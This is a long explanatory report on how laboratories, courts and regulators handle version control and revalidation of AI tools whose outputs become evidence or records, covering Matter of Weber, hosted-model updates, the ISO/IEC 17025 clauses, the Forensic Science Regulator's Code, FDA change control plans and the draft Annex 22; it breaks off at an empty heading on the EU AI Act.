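# Version control and revalidation of AI tools whose outputs become evidence or official records

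## How an AI output becomes a record, and what an update changes

Laboratories, police forces, hospitals and expert witnesses use AI models to write or calculate things that other people later treat as settled, such as a finding in a laboratory report, an officer's account of an arrest, or a note in a patient's file. Often the tool is a hosted model, which runs on a company's servers, so users have no copy of it and the company can change it at any time. People tend to question the record months or years later, when the service may give a different answer to the same request. In laboratory work, version control means recording which version of a tool produced a result and deciding when a new version may replace it. Validation means showing by test that a method is fit for its intended use, with known limits and error rates, and revalidation means repeating all or part of that work after the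 method changes.

In *Matter of Weber* (Schopf, 2024), a New York court had to decide whether Susan Weber, as trustee for her nephew Owen, had wrongly kept a house in the Bahamas that she did not sell until 2022. Owen Weber's expert, Charles Ranson, estimated the loss by assuming that the house had been sold in 2004 and that $250,000 had been invested in a Vanguard index fund. He checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that runs on a large language model, which is software that generates text by predicting what comes next. On the stand, he could not recall what he had typed into Copilot, name the sources behind its answer or explain how it worked.

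Schopf then tested Copilot himself. On a court computer, he asked it what $250,000 in the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund at the end of 2004 would have become by 31 January 2021. The answer was $949,070.97, which did not match Ranson's figure. He got $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000 when the same question was put to Copilot on two other court computers. The three answers differed by at most about $2,800, or 0.3 per cent. Schopf conceded that the differences were small, but said "the fact there are variations at all" put the tool's reliability in doubt. He held that a lawyer must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that such evidence should go through a Frye hearing before a court admits it. Frye, a 1923 decision that New York still follows, requires that a scientific method be generally accepted in its field.

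The case supports a general rule less firmly than it seems to. Schopf had already rejected Ranson's calculations for reasons unrelated to AI. They started more than three years too early, left out the $485,000 the house sold for, and skipped the full analysis that Ranson himself called the industry standard. It is also unclear whether the holding, as worded, covered Ranson's report, because Schopf distinguished material that AI generates from material that a person prepares with AI's help, and Ranson had used Copilot as a check. The three sums show that one service gave varying answers to one question, but not that Microsoft had updated anything. Nobody worked out the correct sum, so it is unknown how far off any of the answers was. The question was also imprecise, because it left open whether to deduct the fund's fees.

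Eric Goldman, a law professor, thought the AI-specific rule was unnecessary. In his blog post *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, he argued that an expert who uses a chatbot should hand over the queries, just as an expert who uses a spreadsheet probably has to hand it over, so that the other side can check the work. On that reading, Ranson's real failure was losing his question. Without it, Schopf could not repeat what Ranson had done and could only ask something similar.

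### Three ways an output gets into the record

Ranson's use of Copilot is one of a class of cases in which a party offers an AI system's conclusion as evidence or relies on it to support their own. The system's conclusion may be a sum, a match between two samples or a probability. In such cases the court needs to know whether the method works, and an update matters because it may change how often the method is wrong. Schopf contrasted Copilot with the DNA software in *People v. Wakefield*, which New York's highest court accepted in 2022. Experts had explained that software's formulas and cited peer-reviewed articles at a full Frye hearing, but nobody had offered similar support for Copilot.

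In other cases, the model writes a draft and a person edits and signs it, as an officer may do with a police report or a doctor with a consultation note. The signed text is the record. A later reader wants to know which words came from the model and whether the signer checked them. An update to the model changes neither fact, but if nobody kept the draft, the update makes it harder to find out what the model wrote.

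An output may also serve only as a lead. For example, a face-search program returns a name, a detective investigates that person, and the prosecution relies on what the detective found. If that evidence is sufficient without the search result, the version of the program may matter little at trial. It matters more if the defence wants to argue that the search identified the wrong person and that the rest of the investigation followed from that mistake.

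An output produced for one of these uses can end up serving another. A lead becomes evidence when a witness cites it to explain why a suspect stood out, and a draft becomes evidence when a lawyer reads the signed report to a court. A laboratory or police force therefore cannot safely decide how much to keep based only on how it first intended to use the output.

### One request to a hosted model

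Suppose a clerk in a toxicology laboratory sends a scanned instrument chart to a hosted model and asks for a short description to put in a report. The request includes a model name. That name may identify a snapshot, which is one fixed version of the model, or it may be an alias, a general name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot at any time. Requesting a named snapshot instead of an alias is called pinning.

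Vendors often point an alias to a new model. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company re-pointed its alias "chat-latest" on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. Google swaps the model behind its "latest" names with every new release and gives two weeks' notice by email. If the clerk's software uses such a name, the model can change without anyone at the laboratory doing anything.

Pinning helps, but a user cannot always tell from a model's name whether it refers to a fixed version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that undated names denote fixed snapshots from the Claude 4.6 generation onwards but are aliases in the generation before it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a single snapshot of that model, under the plain undated name. A specific name can also come to refer to a different model. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on 13 August 2026 and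 deprecated it on 8 October. Google has since automatically sent requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a laboratory that had named the older model would still get answers, but from the newer one.

Next the service converts the scan into a form the model can process. A fault here can spoil the result however good the model is. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed an image encoding bug that had degraded how two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, read pictures, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. The model names stayed the same, so a log that recorded only the name would not distinguish a chart read on 24 September from one read on the 26th, but a log that also recorded the request date would.

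The service may also add material and make choices that the clerk never sees. Microsoft says that Copilot filters the user's prompt, then decides whether to search the web and which language model should respond. It also adds a system message, a set of standing instructions from the company, which Microsoft's description of the 2024 Copilot called a "metaprompt." Any of this could have produced Schopf's three sums, and different search results on different computers would have been enough. According to GeekWire's *Microsoft Copilot will show the underlying web search terms*, Microsoft planned to start showing users the exact web searches behind an answer in October 2024. Ranson had written the report that relied on Copilot that May.

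A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns input into output. Most people use "new model" to mean a model with new weights. A provider may replace the weights by training the model further. It may also store the same weights at lower numerical precision to reduce the cost of running the model, which can alter some answers. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that two hosting companies offered the same openly published model but only one disclosed the precision.

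The weights yield a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a sampling step picks one. Because the pick usually involves chance, two runs on an unchanged system can differ. Some services let the user reduce this variation by lowering the "temperature", which controls the randomness, or by fixing a "seed", which makes the random choices repeat. These controls are becoming less common. GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature, and Google deprecated the setting in July 2026. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the controls reduce variation within one snapshot but don't keep that snapshot in service.

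The system layer is everything around the weights that shapes the output, including hidden instructions, filters, routing and numerical precision. Pinning does not necessarily keep this layer fixed. Anthropic promises not to alter the weights behind a model's identifier, but warns in the same document that changes to its request router, safety filters or sampling can occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. If the clerk uses a chatbot's website rather than a programming interface, even the snapshot is usually unknown. Abraham and Bucknall looked at seven providers that offer both, and none disclosed which dated snapshot its chatbot was using.

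A silent update changes a service's behaviour without the provider publicly tying it to a named version and date. By this definition the image repair of 25 September was not silent, since OpenAI published the date and the models, but a laboratory that did not read the changelog would have been no better off than if it had been.

### What a court or an auditor may want

People who ask for "the version" of an AI tool may want to know which version ran. They may also want a replay, in which someone later runs the same input through the same system and gets the same output. They may want the error rate, or how often the method goes wrong on cases like this one. Or they may want the original input and output, such as the chart itself and the exact words the model returned.

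In the case of the clerk's chart, a laboratory could have any one of these and lack the rest. It might have logged the snapshot's identifier, but the clerk pasted over the model's text, the provider has since retired the snapshot, and nobody ever tested it. The laboratory then knows exactly which version ran but can do little with that knowledge. It might instead have used an open-weight model, whose files a user can download and run unchanged, on an office computer with the seed fixed. The model gives the same description of the chart every time, but no one recorded which release it is, measured its mistakes or saved the clerk's copy. In a third case, the laboratory once compared several hundred of the service's descriptions with an expert's readings and has a sound error rate, but it kept nothing from this chart and does not know which version handled it. Finally, the laboratory might have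 kept the chart and the model's first description in a sealed file and know nothing else. A toxicologist can still compare the two to see whether the description is right.

That last case is the easiest to arrange because it needs no help from the provider. It works because a competent person can check the output against the input. But nobody can confirm a probability that two DNA samples share a source just by looking at it, so confidence in that result has to rest on the error rate.

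A replay can show that an output is repeatable without showing that it is accurate. A program can return the same wrong sum every time, and Copilot's three sums, though different, might all have been close enough for a damages estimate. Replay is useful because an investigator can change one detail of the input, rerun the system and see whether the answer changes. With a hosted model, this is possible only until the provider shuts the model down. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down gpt-4o-transcribe, a speech-to-text model, on 26 February 2027. After that day nobody outside the company will be able to run an interview through it again.

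An error rate is the item an update threatens most directly, because it was measured on a particular system. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) call a claim about a system "bound" if a later party can use the system's name to identify the configuration that was tested. An unbound claim may still be true of the tested system, but nobody can establish that it applies to the one now in use. They argue that claims about hosted models are routinely unbound, and found that OpenAI's own backend identifier varied even under dated snapshots.

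### Accreditation, disclosure and admissibility

Three legal and institutional checks affect how much weight people give an output, and they happen at different times. In accreditation, which comes before any particular case, an outside body examines a laboratory and formally recognises that it meets a standard for named methods. A laboratory that relies on a hosted model therefore has to ask whether its method is still the one the assessors examined.

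In disclosure, which American lawyers call discovery, each side must give the other certain material relevant to its case. How far that duty extends to prompts, drafts and version logs is unsettled. The judge decides whether evidence is admissible, meaning that the court may consider it. Weight is how much the admitted evidence counts. In *Matter of Weber*, Schopf admitted both of Ranson's reports over the trustee's objection but later gave their damages calculations no credit.

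Regulators, legislators and defence lawyers favour different safeguards when the model behind a record can change. Forensic regulators and accreditation bodies, among them the Forensic Science Regulator in England and Wales, want a laboratory to fix its method and revalidate when the method changes, so that the error rate always applies to the version in use. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices that contain AI, lets a manufacturer agree in advance with the agency which changes it may make and how it will test them. A 2025 California law on police reports requires the first draft to be kept and an officer to sign for the final text. Defence lawyers want the opposing party to be able to test the tool and a judge to rule on it. Schopf, who demands a hearing, is closest to their position.

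## Fix the method and revalidate when it changes

A juror cannot tell from a blood-alcohol reading whether the machine works. The reading has value because the laboratory has already run the method on samples of known content and counted the errors. Those results apply only to the method the laboratory tested.

English courts rely on validation work partly because judges find it hard to do themselves. In *R v Hoey*, the trial of a man accused over the Omagh bombing, Justice Weir quoted a parliamentary committee's view that "Judges are not well placed to determine scientific validity without input from scientists." The Forensic Science Regulator, a post first filled in 2008, asks laboratories in the validation guide *Forensic science providers* whether being unable to validate a method means they have no evidence that it is reliable. The courts are less strict. The Court of Appeal held in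 *R v Harris* that judges may consider new methods whose validation is unfinished, so a laboratory can fall short of its own profession's rule and still have its evidence heard.

Laboratories validate a method for a purpose. In *Lundy v The Queen* the Privy Council warned against assuming that a technique doctors use for diagnosis will serve in a criminal trial without further checks. The same caution applies to a language model that has scored well on a medical exam. The Regulator's guide also separates a method from its parts. A laboratory that shows a pipette moves the right volume of liquid has learned little about the DNA profiling its staff use it for. On this reasoning, a clerk who asks a hosted model to describe an instrument chart has to test the whole routine, including the scanner, the wording of the request and the person who reads the answer, and a change to any of these is a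 change to the method.

The rule AI users are most likely to break by mistake separates developing a method from testing it. Under the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2025), the statutory Code of Practice for England and Wales, a laboratory sets its pass marks before testing begins and must declare that the method has failed if it misses any of them. The laboratory may then amend the method and test it again, but it should consider whether reusing the same samples would tune the method to them. Someone who rewords a prompt until all twenty test charts come out right is still developing the method and has not validated it.

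The Regulator also expects laboratories to validate methods that only produce leads, because officers act on leads and often hope to turn them into evidence. This validation can be lighter, as long as investigators know the error rate when they weigh the result. A police force that uses face search only to get a name would still have to find out how often the name is wrong.

### The clauses of ISO/IEC 17025

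ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, and accreditation bodies assess most forensic laboratories against it. The Code cites the 2017 edition. The standard has no clause on AI, but four of its provisions matter when a tool changes.

Clause 7.2.2 requires a laboratory to validate the methods it develops itself and standard methods "used outside their intended scope or otherwise modified". When it changes a validated method, it must determine the effects of the change and validate again if the change affects the original validation. The laboratory makes that judgement itself, and the clause requires only as much validation as the application needs. An assessor can question the judgement later, but usually using the laboratory's own records.

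Clause 7.11 is stricter. It covers the systems a laboratory uses to collect, process, record, report, store or retrieve data. The laboratory must authorise, document and validate any change to such a system before the change takes effect, including changes to its own settings and to commercial off-the-shelf software. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) applies nearly the same wording to AI systems in *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* (2025).

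Testing a new version before using it is harder with a hosted model. A laboratory that runs software on its own computers can wait to install a new version until it has tested it. If the laboratory calls a hosted model through an alias, the provider can change the model behind the alias before the laboratory has tested the new version. Pinning a snapshot prevents this, but only for the weights and only while the snapshot remains available.

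The standard lets a laboratory treat ordinary office software as sufficiently validated if it uses the software for its designed purpose. The Code makes a similar concession for programs such as Word and Excel, but only where they do not directly contribute to results. That distinction is harder to draw now that Microsoft offers Copilot in Word, because a toxicologist can use the same program to fix a comma, which the Code's concession covers, or to interpret a chart, which it does not.

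Clause 7.11 also covers systems that an outside company runs. The laboratory must ensure that the operator meets all the applicable requirements of the standard, and UKAS has repeated this for AI. An AI company may not be able to meet them. Under clause 6.6, on purchased products and services, the laboratory must define what it needs, tell the supplier, set criteria for choosing and monitoring the supplier, and keep records of each step. For a hosted model, that would mean agreeing with the provider on notice of changes and on how long a snapshot will stay available, instead of relying on what the provider publishes.

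Clause 7.5 requires technical records to hold enough information for someone to repeat the work under conditions as close as possible to the original, and to show who did what and when. It does not require identical output, so a laboratory is not in breach if a chatbot words its answer differently on two runs. A missing prompt probably is a breach. Ranson, who lost the question he had asked Copilot, would have failed this clause whichever version he had used.

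American DNA laboratories that take part in the national DNA index have a more specific rule. They must meet the FBI's Quality Assurance Standards for Forensic DNA Testing Laboratories, which have covered software changes in some detail since the 2020 edition. A laboratory must evaluate every modification to its software, decide whether it needs validation studies or other tests, and record which studies it will and will not carry out. If a modification could affect the interpretation of a profile or the statistics, the laboratory must test the software, which may include rerunning old tests to check that existing functions still work. Recording the omitted studies is useful because a defence expert can ask about them years later.

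ILAC-G19, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation's guide for forensic work, lets organisations avoid repeating each other's validation. When one has already validated a method, another may review the records and then verify only that its own staff can perform the method properly. Laboratories seem to use this option less than they could. Gary Pugh, who was the Regulator until July 2025, told peers that 59 organisations were all validating methods independently when he wrote his first annual report (House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, *Forensic science*, 2025). If they all relied on the same hosted model, a single update would lead each of them to do the same revalidation.

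### The Code of Practice in England and Wales

Version 2 of the Forensic Science Regulator's Code came into force on 2 October 2025 with the approval of both Houses of Parliament. It defines 51 forensic activities and applies to 36 of them, from DNA analysis to handwriting. For many of these, a laboratory complies only if UKAS has accredited it to both an international standard and the Code. The Code is admissible in criminal proceedings, so a defence lawyer can cite a breach to argue that the court should exclude the evidence.

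The Code sets a lower threshold for revalidation than the ISO standard. For a minor change, or when replacing equipment with the same make and model, a laboratory must assess the risk, check the change against the original validation and authorise it. It must revalidate when the change has "the potential to influence the results obtained". It may also need a new validation when its routine quality checks show that a method is changing over time. The drafters probably had worn equipment in mind, but this is the provision that would apply to a silent update. A laboratory that ran the same known charts through a hosted model every week might see the answers shift without knowing why, and would then have to investigate.

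Laboratories must also control their software by recording which products are installed on the computers that produce results, ensuring that only specified versions run, and checking from time to time that nobody, such as a visiting service engineer, has altered anything. Yet the same Code requires them to install serious security patches promptly on machines connected to the internet, and to replace software that its vendor no longer supports unless they have recorded a reason to keep it. The usual way to resolve this conflict, which the Code allows, is to isolate the machine from the network so that the validated version can stay unchanged. Laboratories cannot do this with a hosted model, which they can reach only over the internet.

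A laboratory must be able to trace any analytical result to the version of the written method, the instrument, the software version, the operator and the date. For the clerk's chart, that would mean recording at least the snapshot's identifier, the exact request, any settings and the clerk's name. The notes must let another practitioner follow the work without help from the person who did it.

Laboratories must keep validation records, and the means of reading them, for 30 years after they last use the method, but the Code does not require them to keep the software running that long. A laboratory that had validated a method on the short-lived Gemini 3.7 Flash would have to keep the records until the 2050s. A court reviewing an old conviction could then read how well the method had performed on test material, but could not run the model on the disputed chart.

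The Code covers any outside service that performs part of a forensic activity, and the laboratory that buys the service remains responsible for the quality of the work. It treats services that only support the work, such as couriers, more lightly. By that distinction, the Code would probably cover a hosted model that reads a chart but not one that translates a delivery note. The Code also recommends that contracts require cloud companies to store and process evidence only in UK data centres.

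Finally, the practitioner's report to the court must carry one of three declarations: compliance with the Code, compliance under the special rules for new or rarely used methods, or non-compliance. The second and third need an annex on how the practitioner controlled the risk. For non-compliance, the annex covers the competence of the people involved, the validity and documentation of the method, and the suitability of the equipment and premises. According to *Declaration Guidance Version 3* (2026), from the police's Forensic Capability Network (FCN), a single declaration reflects the combined status of all the activities in a report. One unvalidated AI step could therefore determine the declaration for the whole report.

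Practitioners do not have to make the declaration for oral reports or for the early reports that help detectives plan an interview. A lead from an untested tool can therefore shape an investigation without any statement about the tool, even though the Regulator expects the laboratory to have validated it.

### One update, from notice to court

Suppose the toxicology laboratory has a program installed on its own computers that marks the peaks on each chart and calculates how much of a drug each peak represents. The supplier then releases a new version.

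When a supplier announces an update in a release note, the laboratory keeps running the old version while a competent member of staff works out what the update affects. They usually do this with a map of the whole method, from the arrival of the sample to the wording of the report, marking where a fault could occur and what it could do to a case. A new colour scheme needs only a short check against the original validation, but a new rule for separating two overlapping peaks could alter a reported quantity, so the laboratory has to revalidate.

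Before testing a new version, the laboratory sets the pass marks. For example, it might require the program to come within a stated margin of the known concentration and find no drug in blank samples. Someone who knows the field but did not help develop the method should approve the plan. Staff start with simulated case material and move on to real samples only where the law allows. They also review the laboratory's figure for measurement uncertainty. Deciding how many samples to test is harder, and the Code gives no number. If the new version fails, the old one stays in use.

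If the method passes testing, someone who took no part in developing or testing it compares the results with the pass marks. The unit's senior accountable individual, a named senior manager who answers for compliance, then approves the method or delegates the decision. The approval comes with a plain-language summary of the method's strengths, weaknesses and limitations, no longer than two sides of A4. The laboratory updates its written procedure, trains its staff and, if the change is significant, tells UKAS.

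From the switchover date, each case file shows the new version number, and the validation report goes into a library that the defence may be able to see. Under the Code, commercial confidentiality does not override a laboratory's duties of disclosure, and refusing to disclose may prevent a method from being used.

In court, the toxicologist can then declare compliance. If the laboratory had installed the update before testing it, the toxicologist would have had to admit non-compliance for any report written in between. If the tests showed that the new version misread overlapping peaks, the laboratory would have to review the cases it had already reported. It would also have to tell the Regulator if the fault could affect an investigation or a trial.

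These steps are harder to follow with a hosted model. The provider might announce a change by email two weeks ahead, mention it only in a changelog, or give no notice at all. Providers can seldom list what retraining has altered, so the person assessing the impact has little information. When every answer comes from new weights, it is hard to see how anyone could rule out "the potential to influence the results", so in practice the short route for minor changes is unavailable. The laboratory can test the new model beside the old one only while the provider runs both. Once the provider withdraws the old model, the laboratory cannot return to it, and if the new model fails the test, the laboratory has to give up the service.

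The Code's rules for infrequently used methods (those a unit uses no more than once in any three months) suggest a partial remedy. A unit can keep such a method in use by checking it each time, first on reference material and then by testing the real sample more than once. A laboratory with a hosted model could likewise run a set of known charts before each batch of casework. This would catch a large change in the model's behaviour before the batch was run. It would be poor at catching rare errors and would not replace the original validation.

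### What the Regulator and UKAS have told laboratories about AI

The Code's general and technical requirements contain no rule specific to AI, and the Regulators have so far offered more an approach than a policy. Pugh's February 2024 slides, *Using AI in forensic science*, list basic questions. Can AI in forensic science be validated? Is the practitioner still in control, or is expert opinion becoming a joint product of human and machine, or of AI alone?

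By December 2025 Pugh was more confident. He told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that forensic regulators already deal with "human intelligence, comparing fingerprints, which is a cognitive process". Laboratories can't observe an examiner's reasoning directly, so they test the conclusions. They give examiners marks of known origin, have a second examiner reach an independent conclusion, and compare results between laboratories. Pugh thought this gave regulators the right mindset for AI, but said they had yet to see how well their validation systems would work with it.

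Requiring that a model's reasoning be explainable before a laboratory can validate it, as critics often do, would also rule out fingerprint comparison. The comparison with human examiners works less well for updates. An examiner's skill changes slowly, whereas a hosted model can be replaced overnight under the same name. An examiner's mistakes also stay largely in her own cases, while one change to a hosted model reaches every laboratory that uses it on the same day. A laboratory that tested a model as it tests its staff would need to repeat the tests much more often, and would still want to know the model's version number.

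Pugh's successor, Marc Bailey, told the committee that he would take advice from expert groups and borrow good practice from other regulators. He noted that some forensic work, DNA analysis in particular, already uses complex algorithms. That is true, but the comparison is limited because the laboratory chooses which version of a DNA program it runs.

In 2025 UKAS told the bodies it accredits to monitor the outputs of AI systems for trends, take a system out of service if its results look questionable, and examine the effect on earlier work. *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* (2026), a joint bulletin from UKAS and the German accreditation body DAkkS, requires a laboratory that adopts AI to notify its accreditation body, describe the system and its training data, and say where in the process it uses the system and how heavily it relies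 on it. A laboratory that uses a hosted model can pass on only what the provider has published about the training data.

UKAS and DAkkS also distinguish a model that stays fixed after training from one that keeps learning while in use, which may need more rigorous continuous validation. Hosted models fit neither description well. Each snapshot is fixed, but a service reached through an alias changes abruptly when the provider replaces the snapshot behind it. For retesting, it seems safer to treat such a service like a model that keeps learning. Under the bulletin, an AI system may not make final decisions on conformity, such as whether a product meets its specification. Neither document creates new requirements, so an assessor who objects to a laboratory's use of AI has to identify a breach of the underlying standard.

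### Work that the rules do not reach

The procedure protects a case only if people follow it, and many do not. Matt Gantley, the chief executive of UKAS, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that the number of accredited forensic bodies had risen from 71 in 2020 to 92. Over the same period, the share that complied with the Code fell from 68 to 67 per cent. Compliance was lowest in digital forensics, where Gantley expected AI to have a particularly large effect. Pugh's first survey found high or very high compliance in 22 of the 34 activities then under the Code and low or very low compliance in seven. The overall figure fell when he pressed police forces to name every unit doing digital work, because the count then included units that had been missed.

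Lord Stern, a member of the committee, suggested to Gantley that a system which leaves most of the work unaccredited is not fit for purpose. Gantley replied that the organisations had not yet shown they could meet the requirements. Pugh disputed that most of the work is unaccredited. By his count, the police alone carry out seven of the 36 regulated activities, private companies alone carry out 19, and both carry out the other ten, with companies doing the large volumes of DNA and toxicology work. Stern's claim was stronger for digital evidence, most of which the police handle themselves.

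Deadlines have slipped as well. The Code gave organisations that examine crime scenes until 6 April 2027 to gain accreditation. In June 2026 Bailey suspended that requirement in the Forensic Science Regulator's *Regulator's Notification* (2026), after it became clear that many organisations needed more time. They must now have a framework for staff competence in place by the original date, and a risk-based approach to contamination and note-taking by 2 October 2027. An organisation that meets these milestones must still declare non-compliance until it meets the whole Code. This keeps the declarations accurate, but judges who see the same admission in case after case may stop taking notice of it.

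The Code does not yet apply to speech and audio analysis, alcohol calculations or case reviews by defence experts. An officer's written account of an arrest is not on the list of forensic activities, so a police force can change the AI tool that drafts such accounts without revalidating it. Pugh told the committee that the Regulator has no power over organisations outside England and Wales, and cannot investigate or take enforcement action against Crown bodies, which include the National Crime Agency. Bailey asked for the law to make clear that the Code covers cloud data held abroad.

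These gaps have more to do with enforcement than with the rule, and there is some evidence that the rule works when someone applies it. When Pugh wrote to organisations about the risks of estimating a vehicle's speed from CCTV footage, 15 police organisations immediately stopped doing so, and he told them to review their past cases. But accreditation did not prevent what was probably the largest quality failure of his time in office. A company that tested blood in drug-driving cases was fully accredited and appeared to comply with the Code. The company itself reported a problem to the Regulator, and prosecutors later rescinded 1,700 prosecutions. Pugh attributed the failure to inherent risks in forensic science that accreditation does not remove. Courts have not made up for these limits so far. Pugh said lawyers had brought relatively few challenges to admissibility under the Code, partly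 because of the case backlog.

Time is the other difficulty, even for a laboratory that does everything right. A laboratory that relied on OpenAI's "chat-latest" alias would have had to begin three new validations in under four months of 2026. Forensic units have little spare time for this work, which takes staff away from examining phones. The Chartered Society of Forensic Sciences, summarising the same Lords committee's February 2026 report, *Rebuilding forensic science for criminal justice*, puts the digital backlog at more than 20,000 devices, a figure that had barely improved for years. An open-weight model on the laboratory's own computers avoids these forced revalidations, but the laboratory then has to maintain the model itself and accept its faults until it has validated a replacement.

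## Allow change within limits agreed in advance

A laboratory that freezes a method also keeps its faults. If a laboratory could have frozen OpenAI's service on 24 September 2026, it would have kept reading charts with the image bug that OpenAI fixed the next day. Makers of medical software face this problem constantly because they retrain their models as new patient data come in, so they agree the limits of change with a regulator in advance. The regulator approves the kinds of update, the tests and the pass marks. The maker then checks each update against these terms and, if it passes, releases it without asking again.

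A model can also go wrong without changing. In a November 2026 column for Pharmaceutical Online, *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company's tool that sorted manufacturing incidents by risk. Each classification looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. A periodic review then showed that the tool had rated every incident at one site medium or low, though some should have been high. The model had learned from a sterile manufacturing site and looked for words such as "sterile", but this site did packaging. This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but the fault is plausible, and a version log would not have revealed it. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

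### The FDA's change control plan

American law normally requires a manufacturer to seek new authorisation before changing a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Retraining an AI model is often such a change. In December 2022 Congress created an exception in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, under which a manufacturer needs no new application for a change that follows a predetermined change control plan the FDA has already authorised with the device.

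The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what such a plan should contain for a device that uses AI. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) lists the same main topics for the current version, dated August 2025. Manufacturers must follow the statute, but the guidance is not binding.

A plan has three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the performance it should reach. It also states how often the manufacturer expects to update, whether a person or the software will install the change, and whether every device gets it or only those at certain hospitals. The FDA wants a limited number of changes here, each specific enough to test.

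The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It covers collecting new data, retraining, the tests and their pass marks, and how users will receive and learn of the update. Developers must have no access to the test data. If a new version misses a pass mark, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version. It may test again only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

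The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone, the effect of one change on another, and the combined effect of all the changes.

The protocol also guards against slow decline, because the manufacturer compares each new version with both the previous version and the original. For example, a device might detect 90 per cent of emergencies, under a plan that tolerates a loss of two percentage points (the figures are invented). Three updates that each lose 1.5 points would all pass if the manufacturer compared each one only with its predecessor, and the device would end at 85.5 per cent. The second update would fail a comparison with the original, because detection would have fallen by three points to 87 per cent.

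A plan can cover better performance from retraining on the same kind of data, new sources of the same kind of input, and some adjustments for a particular group of the device's existing patients. It cannot change the device's intended use. In one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, the plan for a program that analyses skin lesions lets the maker add smartphones whose cameras meet a stated minimum. Adding a heat-sensing camera or offering a version for patients instead of clinicians would require a new submission.

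The guidance's intensive-care example shows the whole procedure. A program reads a patient's heart trace, blood pressure and blood oxygen from a bedside monitor and sounds an alarm when it detects the onset of instability. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. Its plan requires that the false-alarm rate fall significantly and that sensitivity, the share of real episodes the program catches, stay within a set margin of the original device's. The manufacturer retrains the model as the protocol prescribes, tests it and finds that it meets both conditions. It then updates the labelling, tells users, documents the change in its own quality system and releases the new version without going back to the FDA.

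In a variation on the same example, the retrained model has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as before, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise that ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. An unplanned improvement therefore falls outside the agreed limits, just as a decline would. A manufacturer also needs a new submission if it departs from the agreed method. In an example about ventilator settings, the manufacturer makes a change listed in its plan, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol.

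A manufacturer that departs from its plan generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, which can lead to seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission.

The FDA's appendix of questions is the most useful material for someone who later has to reconstruct a result. It asks how users will see version information when they review the device's outputs, whether they can decline an update, and whether the manufacturer has criteria for returning to an earlier version. It also asks whether the manufacturer will rerun earlier patients' data on the updated model, and whether it plans to tell people if the difference matters clinically. The FDA offers these questions as prompts and notes that not all of them will apply to every device. Manufacturers must keep their quality records for the expected life of the device and for at least two years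 after release. That can be far shorter than the 30 years for which the Forensic Science Regulator's Code requires laboratories to keep validation records.

### Europe's draft rule for medicine manufacture

European regulators began from a stricter position for factories that make medicines. *Annex 22* is a draft chapter on AI for the European Union's guide to good manufacturing practice. The European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of national inspectorates, consulted on it between July and October 2025. The draft would require models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity to be static, meaning they do not learn while in use, and deterministic, meaning identical inputs always give identical outputs. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used" for such work. For less critical tasks, a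 factory could use them if a qualified person takes responsibility for the outputs.

The factory may change a static model, but must document and evaluate any change to the model, the system around it or the process it serves, including changes to the physical objects the model is used to inspect. It must then decide whether to retest, and fully justify any decision not to. It also needs effective ways to detect unauthorised changes. The draft and the FDA's plan therefore both allow updates, but the factory makes its decision each time and defends it to an inspector, while the device maker settles most of the decision with the regulator in advance. The two differ more over models that keep learning in use, which the FDA will consider and the draft excludes, and over determinism, which the draft requires and the FDA's guidance does not.

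The determinism rule in effect requires a tool to give the same output when it is rerun on the same input. A pinned snapshot of a hosted language model would count as static but would normally fail the rule, because sampling involves chance. The rule would not have caught the flaw that Bhandari found.

The final version of Annex 22 may not keep the exclusion of language models. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*, many respondents wanted regulators to judge a tool by its risk and intended use instead of prohibiting a technology. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose drafting group is revising the text, scheduled a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026. The first topic in EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) was regulatory pathways for adaptive and probabilistic models. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports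 that the agency is reassessing the exclusion and has asked experts for possible control measures. In February 2026 the agency expected a final text by the end of the year, but minutes of a June meeting (EMA, 2026) gave early 2027 as the publication date. In November Annex 22 was still a draft and not yet binding.

Lifting the ban might change less than its opponents hope. Drapeau (2026) notes in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that the draft also requires a factory to show that its test data played no part in training the model, record which features drove each decision, and set meaningful confidence thresholds. Nobody outside the provider knows what a language model trained on, and the reasons a model gives for an answer may be made up afterwards. The draft partly answers the objection about test data by allowing a factory to collect that data after training has finished.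 A laboratory could do the same with charts it recorded after the snapshot's release. The objection about reasons is harder to answer.

### The EU AI Act

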